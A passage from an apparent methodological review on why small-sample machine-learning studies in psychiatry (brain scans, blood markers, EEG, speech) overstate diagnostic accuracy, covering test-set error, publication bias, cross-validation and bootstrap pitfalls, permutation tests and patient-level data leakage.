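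Researchers do not know a, so they normally put the measured accuracy into the formula instead. This gives misleading results when the measured accuracy is near 100%. If a model gets all 20 people right, the formula gives a standard error of zero, yet a model with a true accuracy of 86% would also get all 20 right about 5% of the time. Intervals calculated directly from the coin-toss probabilities avoid this problem.

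Cross-validated accuracies have this error too. Cross-validation tests each of the 80 people in the blood-marker dataset once, so n is 80 and the formula gives an error of 5.5 points for an accuracy of 61%. The real error is usually larger, because the models in different rounds share much of their training data.

### 1,000 samples at every size

Flint, Cearns and colleagues (2021) measured this error with real scans in *Systematic misestimation of machine learning performance in neuroimaging studies of depression*. Their data came from the 2018 Predictive Analytics Competition (PAC), in which teams tried to recognise depression from brain structure. The full dataset had 2,240 people, and they discarded patients at random to make the groups equal, which left 1,868 scans, 934 from patients and 934 from controls. The model was a linear support vector machine with default settings, and its inputs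 were 58,255 grey-matter values per scan, one for each point of the brain.

They then imitated small studies by drawing people at random from this dataset. They used every even-handed sample size they could form between 4 and 150 people, with 1,000 samples for each size, in three experiments:

- In the first, each sample served as a complete small study, with leave-one-out cross-validation for the test.
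- In the second, only the training set was small. They tested every model on the same 300 people.
- In the third, only the test set was small. They trained one model on 1,254 people and tested it on small samples from a pool of 300 others.

They also repeated the experiments with a dummy classifier, a rule that ignores the scans and guesses. Its true accuracy is 50% by construction, so any other result is an error of measurement. The results for samples of 20 and 100 people were:

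| What was small | 20 people: average (range) | 100 people: average (range) |
|---|---|---|
| The whole study | 56% (10–95%) | 60% (35–81%) |
| The training set only | 59% (32–69%) | 64% (51–70%) |
| The test set only | 67% (35–95%) | 66% (51–79%) |
| The test set only, guessing | 50% (15–85%) | 50% (39–63%) |

Small training sets produced some very inaccurate models but no extremely accurate ones. The best of the 1,000 models trained on 20 people reached 69% accuracy when tested on 300 people. On small test sets, a single fixed model scored up to 95%, and guessing scored up to 85%. The standard deviation for guessing on 20 people was 11 percentage points, which matches the formula.

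The ends of these ranges depend on the number of draws. A model with a true accuracy of 66% gets at least 19 of 20 people right about three times in 1,000, so 1,000 draws should produce a best score of 95%, but a single team is unlikely to score that high. Although small samples gave more extreme results, complete studies with 20 people were slightly less accurate on average than studies with 100.

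Flint and colleagues repeated the test-size experiment with 48 other combinations of model and feature selection, including random forests, and found the same pattern. They also concluded that training on more than 30 people brought no further gain, but in their own results, average accuracy on the fixed test set rose from 61% with 30 training people to 64% with 90 before levelling off. That is a small gain from tripling the training set, and it concerns one weak signal in one kind of scan.

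### Where the 13% comes from

Flint and colleagues report that the fixed model had a 30% chance of scoring 70% or more on 20 test people and a 13% chance on 100. They also report that it was 61% accurate on a larger group. But if its true accuracy is 61%, the formula gives only about a 4% chance of 70 or more correct answers out of 100.

The explanation is in the supplement to the preprint by Flint and colleagues (2019). The 61% came from a separate group of about 300 people, whereas the same model averaged 66% in the pool that supplied the small test sets. This higher average raises the expected chance to about 23%.

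Two details of the experiment lower the estimate. Each test set of 100 contained a third of the pool, so the results varied less than they would have with 100 newly recruited people each time. The published counts also seem to leave out scores of exactly 70%, since the chances for tests of ten people are the same at the 70% and 75% thresholds. Allowing for both gives about 12%, close to the published 13%.

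One model scored 61% on one group of about 300 people and 66% on another. Each result has a standard error of nearly 3 points, so a 5-point gap could easily arise by chance. Groups of this size are several times larger than most test sets in psychiatry, but they are still too small to distinguish a model that is 61% accurate from one that is 66% accurate.

### When only good results appear in print

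Errors of measurement fall equally on both sides of the true value, so on their own they would not make a whole literature too optimistic. They do so if studies with low accuracies are less likely to be published. Suppose that many teams test models with a true accuracy of 61%, and that only those that measure 70% or more publish:

| People in each test set | Share of teams that publish | Average published accuracy |
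|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28% | 74% |
| 100 | 4% | 71% |
| 400 | about 0.01% | just over 70% |

Every published figure is too high, even though no team has made a mistake. Now suppose, more realistically, that journals accept large studies whatever they find, because those studies were expensive and their results are precise. The published small studies then average 74% accuracy and the large ones 61%. Accuracy would appear to fall as samples grow, even though every model is equally good.

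The difference between small and large test sets grows as the accuracy threshold rises. If 20 teams each test on 20 people, there is about a 70% chance that at least one will reach 80% accuracy. If each team tests on 100 people instead, the chance is well under 1%.

In the first experiment by Flint and colleagues, fewer than 1% of the complete studies with 40 or more people reached 80% accuracy. If luck alone explained the published accuracies of 80 to 95% from studies of that size, there would have to be an enormous number of unpublished failures. Flint and colleagues think that leakage has probably also inflated these accuracies.

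### The correlation between size and accuracy

Neuhaus and Popescu (2018) compared sample size with balanced accuracy in brain-imaging studies of three disorders. Larger studies tended to report lower accuracy in all three. Cearns and colleagues report that the correlation was −0.34 for schizophrenia (p = 0.012, 5,563 participants in total), −0.32 for depression (p = 0.053, 2,042 participants) and −0.43 for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (p = 0.044, 8,084 participants). The result for depression narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance.

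These correlations are moderate. Squaring them shows that sample size accounts for 10% to 18% of the variation in accuracy. The rest could come from differences in the type of scan, the patients and the analysis.

Neuhaus and Popescu were commenting on a review that had estimated an average accuracy of 77% across depression studies and found no effect of sample size. In their answer, *Reply to: Sample Size, Model Robustness, and Classification Accuracy*, Kambeitz, Cabral and colleagues (2018) accepted that small samples carry a risk of inflated results but objected to the use of simple correlations. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so its relation to sample size is unlikely to be linear, and a simple correlation does not account for other differences between studies. They proposed drawing smaller samples from large datasets instead, which Flint and colleagues did.

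A later review, *Deep learning applications for the classification of psychiatric disorders using neuroimaging data*, supports some of that caution. It reports a rank correlation of −0.32 between sample size and accuracy (p = 0.02) across deep-learning studies of several disorders. The pattern was less consistent within single disorders, with a correlation of −0.42 for autism, which was borderline significant, and 0.02 for schizophrenia. Part of the overall correlation may therefore come from comparing different disorders. However, the review included so few studies of each disorder that it could easily have missed a real trend within one.

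### Small samples may be easier to classify

Another explanation for the same trend is that the high accuracies are real. Schnack and Kahn (2016), in *Detecting Neuroimaging Biomarkers for Psychiatric Disorders*, plotted published accuracies for schizophrenia against sample size. Studies with up to about 60 people per group reached roughly 90%. In larger studies the best accuracies fell steadily, to below 70% with more than 150 people per group.

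Schnack and Kahn attribute the fall in accuracy as samples grow mainly to differences among the patients. A team that needs 30 patients can restrict recruitment to one age range, one stage of illness and one hospital, but a team that needs 300 has to relax its criteria and recruit over a wider area. If schizophrenia affects different parts of the brain in different patients, a model can find a pattern that nearly everyone in the small group shares, but the larger group may have no such pattern.

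They put this into a simple model. Let d be the distance between the average scores of patients and controls, in standard deviations. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width and the groups are the same size, then

accuracy = Φ(d / 2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. A homogeneous sample with d = 2 gives an accuracy of 84%. Now take two such samples that share a fraction f of the brain differences that identify patients. Training on both together multiplies d by √((1 + f) / 2). Training on one and testing on the other multiplies it by f. With half the differences in common, the accuracy is:

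| Training and testing | d | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Within one homogeneous sample | 2.00 | 84% |
| Within the two samples combined | 1.73 | 81% |
| Trained on one, tested on the other | 1.00 | 69% |

On this account, the small study's 84% is correct for the kind of patient it recruited but doesn't predict how accurate the model will be for other patients. A large study reports a lower accuracy, though its model's accuracy should drop less when researchers apply it elsewhere.

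Schnack and Kahn's evidence is consistent with their model but does not establish it. They chose the curve in their plot by eye, and it follows the highest accuracies, which luck and selective publication inflate most. Only a few of the schizophrenia studies tested their diagnostic models on an independent sample. Accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points in two smaller studies and by 1 point in the one large study, as Schnack and Kahn expected. It rose in two others, which they attribute mostly to luck in the test. They acknowledge that publication bias may contribute to the trend.

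They also point to Alzheimer's disease, where accuracy seems to stay high even in very large samples, and suggest that its more precise definition makes the patients more alike. Test error could produce the same contrast. If a model's true accuracy is 90%, a lucky result can exceed it by at most 10 percentage points, and teams that usually measure about 90% have few disappointing results to leave unpublished.

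Flint and colleagues reply that their small samples were drawn at random from one dataset, with no stricter criteria than the large ones, and still gave extreme results. Even the dummy classifier, which does not use patients' characteristics, gave such results. This shows that extreme accuracies do not require homogeneous samples. The experiment cannot rule out that homogeneity raises accuracy in real small studies, because random sampling removed that influence.

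Test error alone probably doesn't explain the extreme accuracies reported for schizophrenia. If the true accuracy were 70%, a study with 50 people per group would measure 90% or more less than twice in a million attempts. Either the samples with accuracies that high really were easier to classify, or something else, such as leakage, inflated the results.

### How to tell the two explanations apart

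Researchers could test whether homogeneity raises accuracy by drawing two kinds of small sample from a large dataset. Some would be random, and others would contain only people of one sex, a similar age and the same stage of illness. Researchers would train a model on each sample and test it on many held-out people of the same kind. If homogeneity matters, the narrow samples should give a higher average accuracy. If the high figures come only from chance error in small test sets, the averages should be about equal.

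The other way is to follow up a small study that reports 90% accuracy by recruiting a few hundred more people with the same criteria at the same hospital, and a few hundred people of a different kind elsewhere. If homogeneity explains the original result, accuracy should stay near 90% in the first group and fall in the second. If the result was luck, accuracy should fall in both.

Schnack and Kahn recommend a similar approach, training a model in each of two independent samples and testing it in the other. The drop in accuracy then indicates how much the two patient groups have in common, but only if both samples are large enough to measure it. With 30 people in a test sample, a 10-point drop is within ordinary sampling error.

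Winter, Blanke and colleagues (2024) ran a version of the first experiment for depression in *A Systematic Evaluation of Machine Learning-Based Biomarkers for Major Depressive Disorder*. They trained models on 1,801 people and then on narrower groups: men only, women only, people aged 24 to 28, patients in a current episode, and patients with repeated episodes. The best balanced accuracy in any narrower group was 61.7%, compared with 62.0% in the full sample.

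Winter and colleagues caution that the subgroups also had fewer people for training, which could have hidden a benefit. Of the 856 patients, 599 had current symptoms and 297 had repeated episodes. The smaller training sets probably reduced accuracy only slightly, given how little training size mattered in the PAC data. If uniform samples accounted for accuracies of 80 or 90%, these subgroups should have shown at least part of the gain.

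*Multi-site benchmark classification of major depressive disorder using machine learning* supports the same conclusion. The study is by the ENIGMA consortium, which pools brain scans from many countries. Accuracy stayed close to chance when the researchers divided people by sex, age at first episode, number of episodes or use of antidepressants.

*AI-based dimensional neuroimaging system for characterizing heterogeneity in brain structure and function* contains a possible counterexample. Among the recent multi-site studies of structural scans that it lists, the highest accuracy was 75%, in a cohort whose patients were all in a current episode. But that cohort had 230 patients and 77 controls, so labeling all 307 people as depressed would also have been 75% accurate. The figure therefore supports homogeneity as the explanation only if it is a balanced accuracy.

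Depressed patients do not seem much easier to recognise from a scan when they are divided into groups that clinicians can easily identify. Biological subgroups that cut across age, sex and episode might still be easier to recognise. The question is more open for schizophrenia, where the differences in the brain are larger.

### What large studies find

The PAC competition was a good test of whether better methods could reach the high accuracies. Its 49 teams, with about 170 members in total, could use any method on 1,792 scans. The organisers kept back another 448 scans until the end. According to Flint and colleagues, accuracies on these held-back scans ranged from 60 to 65%, and the complex models, including deep learning, did no better than simple ones.

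The winning team's balanced accuracy was 65%, with a sensitivity of 53% and a specificity of 77%. For a balanced accuracy, the error combines the two groups:

standard error = ½ √(sensitivity(1 − sensitivity) / patients + specificity(1 − specificity) / controls)

With 273 patients and 175 controls, this comes to about 2 points, as large as the gap between first and fifth place. The winner's 65% is probably slightly too high, because it was the best of 49 results on one test set. In ordinary accuracy, the winner classified about 62% of the test people correctly, little better than the 61% it would have scored by calling everyone depressed.

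Winter and colleagues searched more widely, training 2.4 million models on scans of brain structure, brain activity and the connections between regions. They used nested cross-validation, which keeps the choice of settings separate from the test. The best model for each combination of scan and method had a balanced accuracy between 48.1% and 62.0%, and combining all the types of scan did not help. Questionnaires about childhood maltreatment and social support reached 70.5% and 70.6% in the same cohort, so the people could be told apart to some extent. Correcting for unreliable diagnoses would have raised the best scan results to only about 73%.

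The agreement between PAC and Winter and colleagues is weaker evidence than it would be if their samples were independent, because more than half the people in the PAC dataset came from the same Marburg–Münster study that supplied Winter and colleagues' participants. But other datasets give similar or lower results. Winter, Cearns and colleagues (2021), in *From multivariate methods to an AI ecosystem*, cite a study of more than 3,400 people from the UK Biobank with accuracies of 50 to 60%.

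The ENIGMA benchmark included 5,365 people and had a balanced accuracy of about 62%, which dropped to about 52% after the researchers adjusted the measurements for differences between sites. At least part of the original signal may have come from where people were scanned. Goya-Maldonado and colleagues used a larger sample from the same consortium and also found accuracies close to chance at new sites.

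Larger training sets have not made brain scans sufficient to diagnose depression. Jiang, Brianceau and colleagues, in *Applying machine-learning and deep-learning to predict depression from brain MRI*, trained models on 987 people with depression and 3,934 controls from the UK Biobank, and tested them on 2,422 others. The University of Queensland's Institute for Molecular Bioscience, in *Large-scale study shows why brain scans alone won't diagnose depression* (2026), said the study found some clues in the scans but did not produce a diagnostic tool.

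One large study is an exception. *Effective connectivity signatures in major depressive disorder* (2023) used brain activity to estimate which regions influence which others, and reports 94% accuracy in one multi-site dataset and 95% in another. Chance cannot raise a model's accuracy from 62% to 94% when the test set is large. Perhaps these directed connections carry information that other measurements miss. But the researchers first used statistical tests to select the 97 connections that best separated patients from controls. If that selection included people in the test set, accuracy would be high even if the data were noise.

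## Cross-validation and the bootstrap with few patients

Small studies usually rely on cross-validation, or sometimes the bootstrap, because these methods use every participant for both training and testing. Both can give misleading results when there are few patients, and the usual formulas overstate the precision of those results.

### What cross-validation estimates

The blood-marker model's cross-validated accuracy of 77.5% is an average over five models, not a measurement of the final one. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) argue in *Cross-validation* that such a figure is best read as the average performance of models that the same procedure would produce from other samples of the same size. For ordinary linear regression with normally distributed errors, they proved that once the feature values are fixed, the cross-validated error is statistically independent of the final model's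 true error, so a team could not tell from it that their final model was unusually poor.

*Scientific knowledge is possible with small-sample classification* describes the same problem in real patients. Researchers drew 50 people at random from 295 with breast cancer, trained a model on ten selected genes to separate good from poor prognoses, and estimated its error by leave-one-out. They then measured its error in the other 245 people. Across 10,000 repetitions, the estimated error had almost no relation to the true error.

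Schulz-Kümpel, Fischer and colleagues (2024) write in *Constructing Confidence Intervals for "the" Generalization Error* that the gap between a particular model and the average model is often negligible, but can be substantial for random forests with many features.

### Comparing the schemes

Each model in cross-validation has fewer training people than the final model, so the result tends to be slightly too low. The learning curve used earlier as an example, with an error of 25% + 1/√n, gives an idea of the size of this bias:

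| Scheme for 80 people | People in each training set | Models to train | Bias (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single split | 60 | 1 | −1.7 |
| Five-fold | 64 | 5 | −1.3 |
| Ten-fold | 72 | 10 | −0.6 |
| Ten-fold, repeated five times | 72 | 50 | −0.6 |
| Leave-one-out | 79 | 80 | −0.1 |

Leave-one-out has the least bias, and *Individualized Early Prediction of Familial Risk of Dyslexia*, a small study of infants' vocabulary, uses it instead of k-fold for that reason. But on this curve it gains only half a point over ten-fold, while chance error with 80 people is about 5 points. It also requires 80 rounds of training, which is fast for logistic regression but slow for a large neural network.

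A single split takes the least computation but is usually the least precise validation method, because it tests the model on the fewest people. This holds even in very large datasets if the outcome is rare. Coley, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical evaluation of internal validation methods for prediction in large-scale clinical data*, predicted suicide after 9.6 million mental health visits, only 2,318 of which preceded a suicide. When they trained on half the patients and tested on the other half, the confidence interval for the AUC was 36% wider than with cross-validation.

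Varoquaux (2017), in *Cross-validation failure*, compared leave-one-out cross-validation with 50 random splits that each held back 20% of the data. He simulated two groups that a linear support vector machine could tell apart with about 75% accuracy, then checked the cross-validated accuracy against the accuracy on 10,000 new cases. With 100 simulated people, the two accuracies were within about 10 percentage points of each other 90% of the time for leave-one-out, and within about 8 points for the random splits.

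Varoquaux then replaced the trained model with the best possible rule, which does not depend on the training data. The errors were about as large as before, and identical for the two schemes. Most of the error therefore came from which people were in the sample, and changing how they are split cannot remove that error. Repeating k-fold with new random splits averages out only the variation from the split. Cearns and colleagues report that three to five repeats are common, although researchers dispute whether they make the estimate more stable.

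Published accuracies also differ by validation scheme. In *Machine learning and MRI-based diagnostic models for ADHD*, Zhang-James, Razavi and colleagues (2020) reviewed 55 studies that used brain scans to recognise attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. They found higher average accuracies with k-fold and leave-one-out cross-validation than with held-out test sets, and concluded that cross-validation inflates performance. However, all but one of the 23 studies with held-out tests used the same multi-site dataset, so the difference may be partly because that dataset is harder to classify.

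Ten-fold cross-validation, preferably repeated a few times, is a sensible default for most small studies. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues note that earlier comparisons broadly agree that it reliably estimates average performance. With 40 patients and 40 controls, each part can contain four of each, which avoids the slight class imbalance that leave-one-out creates in the training data.

### Why leave-one-out can fall below 50%

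Suppose a dataset has ten patients and ten controls, and their features are pure noise. A model trained on it may simply predict whichever group is more common in its training set. When researchers leave out one patient for testing, nine patients and ten controls remain, so the model wrongly predicts "control". When they leave out a control, it wrongly predicts "patient" for the same reason. After all 20 rounds, its estimated accuracy is 0%, although its true accuracy is 50%.

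A larger sample does not help this model. *Bootstrapping the out-of-sample predictions for efficient and accurate cross-validation* gives the same example with 50 people in each group, and the result is still 0%.

The AUC fails in the same way. If the model uses the share of patients in its training set as its predicted probability, every held-out patient gets 9/19, or 47%, and every held-out control gets 10/19, or 53%. Every patient ranks below every control, so the AUC is 0. A team that mistook this for a real but reversed signal and flipped the predictions would report an AUC of 1 for a model with no diagnostic information.

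Most models also use the features, which partly hides the shift. In a logistic regression with very small feature weights, the constant b₀ is about ln(9/10) = −0.105 when a patient is left out and +0.105 when a control is. Suppose the features add random variation to the scores with a standard deviation s. The expected AUC is then roughly

AUC = Φ(−0.211 / (s√2))

This is 0.44 when s = 1 and 0.31 when s = 0.3. A strong penalty on the weights makes the fault worse by making s small.

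In *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2025) measured the bias on random data, where a fair test should give an AUC of 0.5. Logistic regression with a ridge penalty averaged 0.23 and random forests averaged 0.48. Because the bias is largest for strongly penalised models, researchers who choose the penalty by leave-one-out will tend to pick one that is too weak.

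The remedy is to keep the proportion of patients the same in every training set. In stratified five-fold cross-validation of the 20 people, each part holds two patients and two controls, which leaves eight of each for training. Stratification removes the fault completely only if the numbers divide evenly. For leave-one-out, Austin and colleagues propose also dropping a random member of the other group from the training set each time. Every model then trains on nine patients and nine controls, or on the same fixed mix if the groups differ in size.

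On random data, this correction brought the average AUC back to 0.5. In 49 public datasets that Austin and colleagues reduced to 50 cases each, it raised the median AUC from 0.74 to 0.81. In four reanalyses of published medical models, it raised the AUC by at most about 0.02. The error is largest when the signal is weak, as it seems to be in brain scans of people with depression.

### Unbiased results from pure noise

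*Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size* (Vabalas, Gowen and colleagues, 2019) is often cited for the claim that k-fold cross-validation itself is too optimistic. Vabalas and colleagues generated 50 noise features for between 20 and 1,000 people, selected a subset of the features, and trained support vector machines and logistic regressions. Their k-fold accuracy estimates were well above 50% in small samples and still too high with 1,000 people.

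But in that condition they had selected the features and tuned the model on the whole dataset before splitting it, so data from the people in the test set had already been used to build the model. When they used nested cross-validation instead, repeating both steps inside each training set, accuracy stayed around 50% at every sample size. A single split did equally well. The bias came from selecting features and tuning before the split, and k-fold cross-validation doesn't cause it when researchers carry out every step within the training folds.

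Vabalas and colleagues also simulated a real signal by shifting ten of the 50 features by half a standard deviation. With training and test data properly separated, accuracy rose with sample size and levelled off at about 77% with 700 people. The best possible rule would reach about 79%, since the ten shifts together put the groups √10 × 0.5 = 1.58 standard deviations apart. Selecting features before splitting the data often gave 100% accuracy in samples of fewer than 60 people.

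This could explain some of the trend in published studies. In 55 studies of autism, with a median of 80 people, Vabalas and colleagues found a correlation of −0.70 between accuracy and the logarithm of the sample size. We can't tell from the correlation how many of those studies made the mistake, because selective publication and easier samples would produce a similar trend.

### The optimism-corrected bootstrap

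The bootstrap imitates the recruitment of new samples by drawing repeatedly from the existing one. In the version that clinical researchers often use, they estimate how much a model flatters itself on its own training data and subtract that amount. For the 80 people with blood markers, the steps are:

1. Train the model on all 80 people and measure its AUC on the same 80. This is the apparent AUC.
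2. Draw 80 people at random from the dataset with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
3. Repeat every training step on this bootstrap sample.
4. Measure the new model's AUC on the bootstrap sample and on the original 80 people. The first minus the second is the optimism.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several hundred times and average the optimism.
6. Subtract the average from the apparent AUC.

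If the apparent AUC is 0.95, and the bootstrap models average 0.96 on their own samples and 0.86 on the original data, the optimism is 0.10 and the corrected AUC is 0.85.

Step 4 is the weak point. A bootstrap sample contains about 63% of the original people on average, so the test on the original data is mostly a test on people whose data were used to fit the model. This does little harm to a logistic regression with a few features, which cannot memorise individuals, but it is a bigger problem for a random forest with deep trees, which nearly can.

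If a model memorises its training data and guesses for everyone else, its true accuracy on a dataset of pure noise is 50%, but the bootstrap's optimism correction gives about 82%. The model's apparent accuracy is 100%, and so is the accuracy of each bootstrap model on the sample used to train it. On the original data, each bootstrap model is right for the roughly 63% of people who were in its sample and for half of the other 37%, which makes about 82%. The estimated optimism is therefore 18 percentage points, which is subtracted from the apparent accuracy of 100%.

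*Evidence of Inflated Prediction Performance*, a commentary in *Clinical Psychological Science*, points out that many suicide studies in which machine learning beat linear models had paired random forests with this bootstrap. In a simulation and a real dataset, the pairing gave highly inflated results. With proper validation, the machine-learning models had no advantage over linear ones.

Coley and colleagues found the same problem in their suicide data. Their random forest's AUC was 0.88 by the optimism-corrected bootstrap, 0.83 by cross-validation, and 0.81 in visits from the following years. They studied one dataset and one kind of model, so they could not tell whether the forest, the rare outcome or the number of predictors caused the bootstrap's overestimate. The memorising example shows that a model's flexibility alone is enough to cause one.

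One recommendation is to check the bootstrap against a method that tests only on unseen people. *The Differences Between Individuals Engaging in Nonsuicidal Self-Injury and Suicide Attempt* used both ten-fold cross-validation and the bootstrap, which makes this check possible. If the two disagree for a flexible model, the cross-validated figure is safer.

### Overlapping folds and confidence intervals

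Many papers report the average score across folds with a standard error, calculated as the standard deviation of the fold scores divided by the square root of the number of folds. That formula assumes the scores are independent. In five-fold cross-validation of 80 people, any two training sets of 64 share 48 people. Each person is in one test fold and four training sets, so one unusual patient can affect all five scores.

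Scores also vary a great deal from fold to fold. In Zantvoort and colleagues' data on users of online mental health programmes, the AUC of a single fold had a standard deviation of 0.20 with 100 people in the dataset and 0.03 with 3,654. Averaging the folds reduces this variation, but by less than the formula implies.

The formula for the error bar becomes less accurate as researchers add splits. Fifty random splits of 100 people, with 20 in each test set, give 1,000 predictions, but they still come from only 100 people. The formula treats each split as a new experiment, so the error bar keeps shrinking.

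A correction by the researchers Claude Nadeau and Yoshua Bengio allows for the overlap. For J random splits whose scores have a standard deviation s, it gives

standard error = s × √(1/J + test size / training size)

The usual formula has only the 1/J. With 50 splits that hold back 20% of the data, the correction changes 0.02 under the root to 0.27, which makes the standard error 3.7 times as large. Applying it to Varoquaux's simulations gives these 90% error bars, in percentage points:

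| People | Usual formula | Corrected | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | ±3.4 | ±12.5 | ±15.3 |
| 100 | ±2.0 | ±7.3 | ±8.1 |
| 300 | ±1.1 | ±4.0 | ±4.1 |
| 1,000 | ±0.6 | ±2.2 | ±2.1 |

The correction works well here, though its intervals are still somewhat too narrow in the smallest samples. For leave-one-out cross-validation with 100 people, the usual formula gave an error of ±7.4 points, but the actual error was ±10.3.

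Bates and colleagues tested a common alternative, which calculates the standard error from all the individual predictions instead of the fold averages. They simulated 90 people with 1,000 features, four of which were related to the outcome, and trained a logistic regression with a lasso penalty. The intervals should have missed the true error 10% of the time but missed it 31% of the time. They would have had to be about 1.6 times as wide to achieve the intended 10%.

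Their own solution estimates the error of cross-validation directly. They set one fold aside, cross-validate within the rest, and compare the result with the error on the fold they set aside. Part of the squared difference is only chance variation in that one fold, so they subtract an estimate of it. Averaging over all folds and many random splits shows how far cross-validation tends to miss. (They call this nested cross-validation too, but its purpose is a confidence interval, whereas Vabalas and colleagues used nesting to keep model-building away from the test people.)

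Nested cross-validation with ten folds trains about 100 models per repetition. *Fast Computation of Nested Cross-Validation for Penalized Regression* (2026) develops a faster way to do this for penalized models. Confidence intervals for the cross-validated AUC need their own formulas because the AUC compares pairs of people. Statisticians have not agreed on a best method, and no formula gives an unbiased estimate of the variance of k-fold cross-validation in every situation.

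For a rough check, Varoquaux suggests assuming an error of ±15 percentage points with 30 people, ±10 with 100, ±6 with 300 and ±3 with 1,000. By this rule, the blood-marker model's measured accuracy of 77.5% has an error of about ±11 points, so its true accuracy could plausibly be from 66% to 89%.

### Testing against shuffled labels

The label-shuffling check for overfitting can also give a p-value, which shows how often a result this good would arise if the features had nothing to do with the diagnosis. In this label-permutation test, researchers shuffle the 80 diagnoses many times. After each shuffle they repeat every step, including any feature selection and every round of cross-validation, and record the accuracy. The p-value is

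p = (1 + number of shuffled results at least as good as the real one) / (1 + number of shuffles)

If three of 999 shuffled datasets reach 77.5%, p is 4/1,000, or 0.004. The shuffled analyses have the same overlapping folds as the real one, so the test needs no formula for the dependence between folds. It also accounts for the leave-one-out fault, which can push the shuffled results below 50% just as it can the real one.

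The shuffling of labels has to match how the researchers collected the data. *Multivariate decoding of cerebral blood flow measures in a clinical model*, a study of pain after surgery, used several scans from each person, taken before and after the operation. The researchers therefore permuted the labels at the level of the person and reran the complete leave-one-out procedure 1,000 times.

Cearns and colleagues recommend a permutation test with any cross-validation scheme, but Varoquaux estimated from a rough literature search that only about 15% of studies that decode brain activity from scans used one. A low p-value does not make a model useful. With 1,000 people, an accuracy of 55% would easily pass the test but be far too low for diagnosis.

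### Faults shared by the whole dataset

Suppose researchers drew blood from all 40 patients in the morning and from the controls in the afternoon. Cortisol normally falls during the day, so the patients will have higher levels whether or not depression affects cortisol. Every fold contains the same difference. A model that uses this difference to separate the groups will do well in cross-validation and in the bootstrap. It will also pass the permutation test, because shuffling the diagnoses breaks their link with the time of the blood draw too.

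A model's diagnostic accuracy does not reveal which differences it has used, so finding such a fault takes information about how the researchers collected the data. In *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning*, Datta and Miranda Soberanis (2026) examined a public dataset of gene activity in the blood of 40 people with Parkinson's disease and 19 controls. They found in a separate analysis that gene activity predicted the wave of recruitment in which a person had joined, even among patients with the same diagnosis.

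Cross-validation also cannot detect labelling errors that occur throughout the dataset. If the interviewers regularly mistake bipolar disorder for depression, a model that repeats their mistake counts as correct in every fold. Leaving out one site at a time can expose errors that differ between sites, but not errors that all the sites share.

Internal validation also assumes that future patients will resemble the present ones. In Coley and colleagues' data, suicides followed 24 of every 100,000 visits up to 2014 and 19 afterwards. As a result, suicides followed a smaller share of the visits the models flagged as high-risk than any internal method had estimated.

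## Data from test patients that reaches the training set

Cross-validation measures accuracy in new people only if the model was trained without any data from the test people. In the blood-marker example this is easy to arrange, because each person is one row of the table. Many other psychiatric datasets have dozens or hundreds of rows per person. An EEG (electroencephalogram) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp for several minutes, and researchers usually cut the recording into segments of a few seconds to give the model more examples. They also cut speech into clips, brain scans into slices and phone data into days.

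When a dataset has many rows per person and researchers assign rows to the training and test sets at random (a record-level split), nearly everyone ends up in both sets. A model can then learn to recognise a person in the test set and return the label attached to that person's training rows. A patient-level split prevents this by keeping all of each person's rows in the same set, whether that person is a patient or a control.

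### Predicting random labels

Suppose researchers record 20 people and cut each recording into 100 segments, which gives 2,000 rows. They ignore the real diagnoses and label ten people at random as "patients". Then they run five-fold cross-validation with a record-level split, so for each test segment, the training set contains about 80 segments from the same person.

A nearest-neighbour model finds the training segment most similar to the test segment and copies its label. Let q be the share of test segments whose nearest neighbour comes from the same person. The model labels all of these correctly. For the rest, the nearest neighbour comes from one of the 19 other people, nine of whom have the same label as the test person. If all 19 are equally likely, then

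accuracy = q + (1 − q) × 9/19

| Segments matched to the right person (q) | Accuracy on random labels |
|---|---|
| 5% (guessing who it is) | 50% |
| 25% | 61% |
| 50% | 74% |
| 90% | 95% |
| 100% | 100% |

With a patient-level split, the training set contains nothing from the test person, and accuracy averages 50%.

The 2,000 rows also make the result look precise. At 50% accuracy, the standard error for 2,000 independent tests is about 1 percentage point. But if the model tends to classify a person's segments all correctly or all incorrectly, there are effectively only 20 tests, and the standard error is about 11 points.

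A label-permutation test exposes the leak only if the researchers shuffle the diagnoses between people. Models trained on the shuffled data are then about as accurate as the model trained on the real data. If the researchers shuffle between segments instead, each person's segments have mixed labels, so recognising the person no longer helps. Accuracy on the shuffled data falls to about 50%, and the leaky result looks highly significant.

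### How well recordings identify people

In *Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection*, Racz and Csukly (2026) measured how similar EEG segments are to each other in three public datasets. Segments from the same person were much more similar to each other than to segments from other people with the same diagnosis. Plotted in two dimensions, the segments formed tight clusters by person, with no clear division between patients and controls.

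Speech is just as specific to the individual. In *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?*, Yeh, Sun and colleagues (2026) used DAIC-WOZ, a set of 189 recorded interviews, one per participant, with labels from a depression questionnaire. They set aside 38 speakers and used half of each speaker's clips as the test set. One training set had 5,117 clips from other people only. For the second, they replaced 714 of those clips with the test speakers' remaining clips, so the test set and the amount of training data stayed the same.

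They trained Wav2Vec 2.0, a pretrained speech network, on each set. Its accuracy was 58.7% when the test speakers were absent from the training data and 97.7% when they were in it. In the second condition, it could also identify which of the 38 speakers was talking with 91% accuracy, compared with 2.6% by chance. A model that was always right when it identified the speaker, and 58.7% accurate otherwise, would be about 96% accurate, close to the measured 97.7%.

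Even the 58.7% is only 3.9 percentage points above the 54.8% accuracy of another configuration, whose published scores match those of a model that gives every clip the same label.

Recognisable voices cause a large leak only if the model uses them. When Yeh and colleagues left the speech network unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on its output, 96% of speakers could be identified from that output, but accuracy for depression was 77%. They also penalised the network during training for output that identified the speaker. This reduced speaker identification to 67%, but accuracy for depression was still 95% on speakers who were also in the training set, against 62% on new speakers. Such methods therefore cannot replace a patient-level split.

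### The same data with two kinds of split

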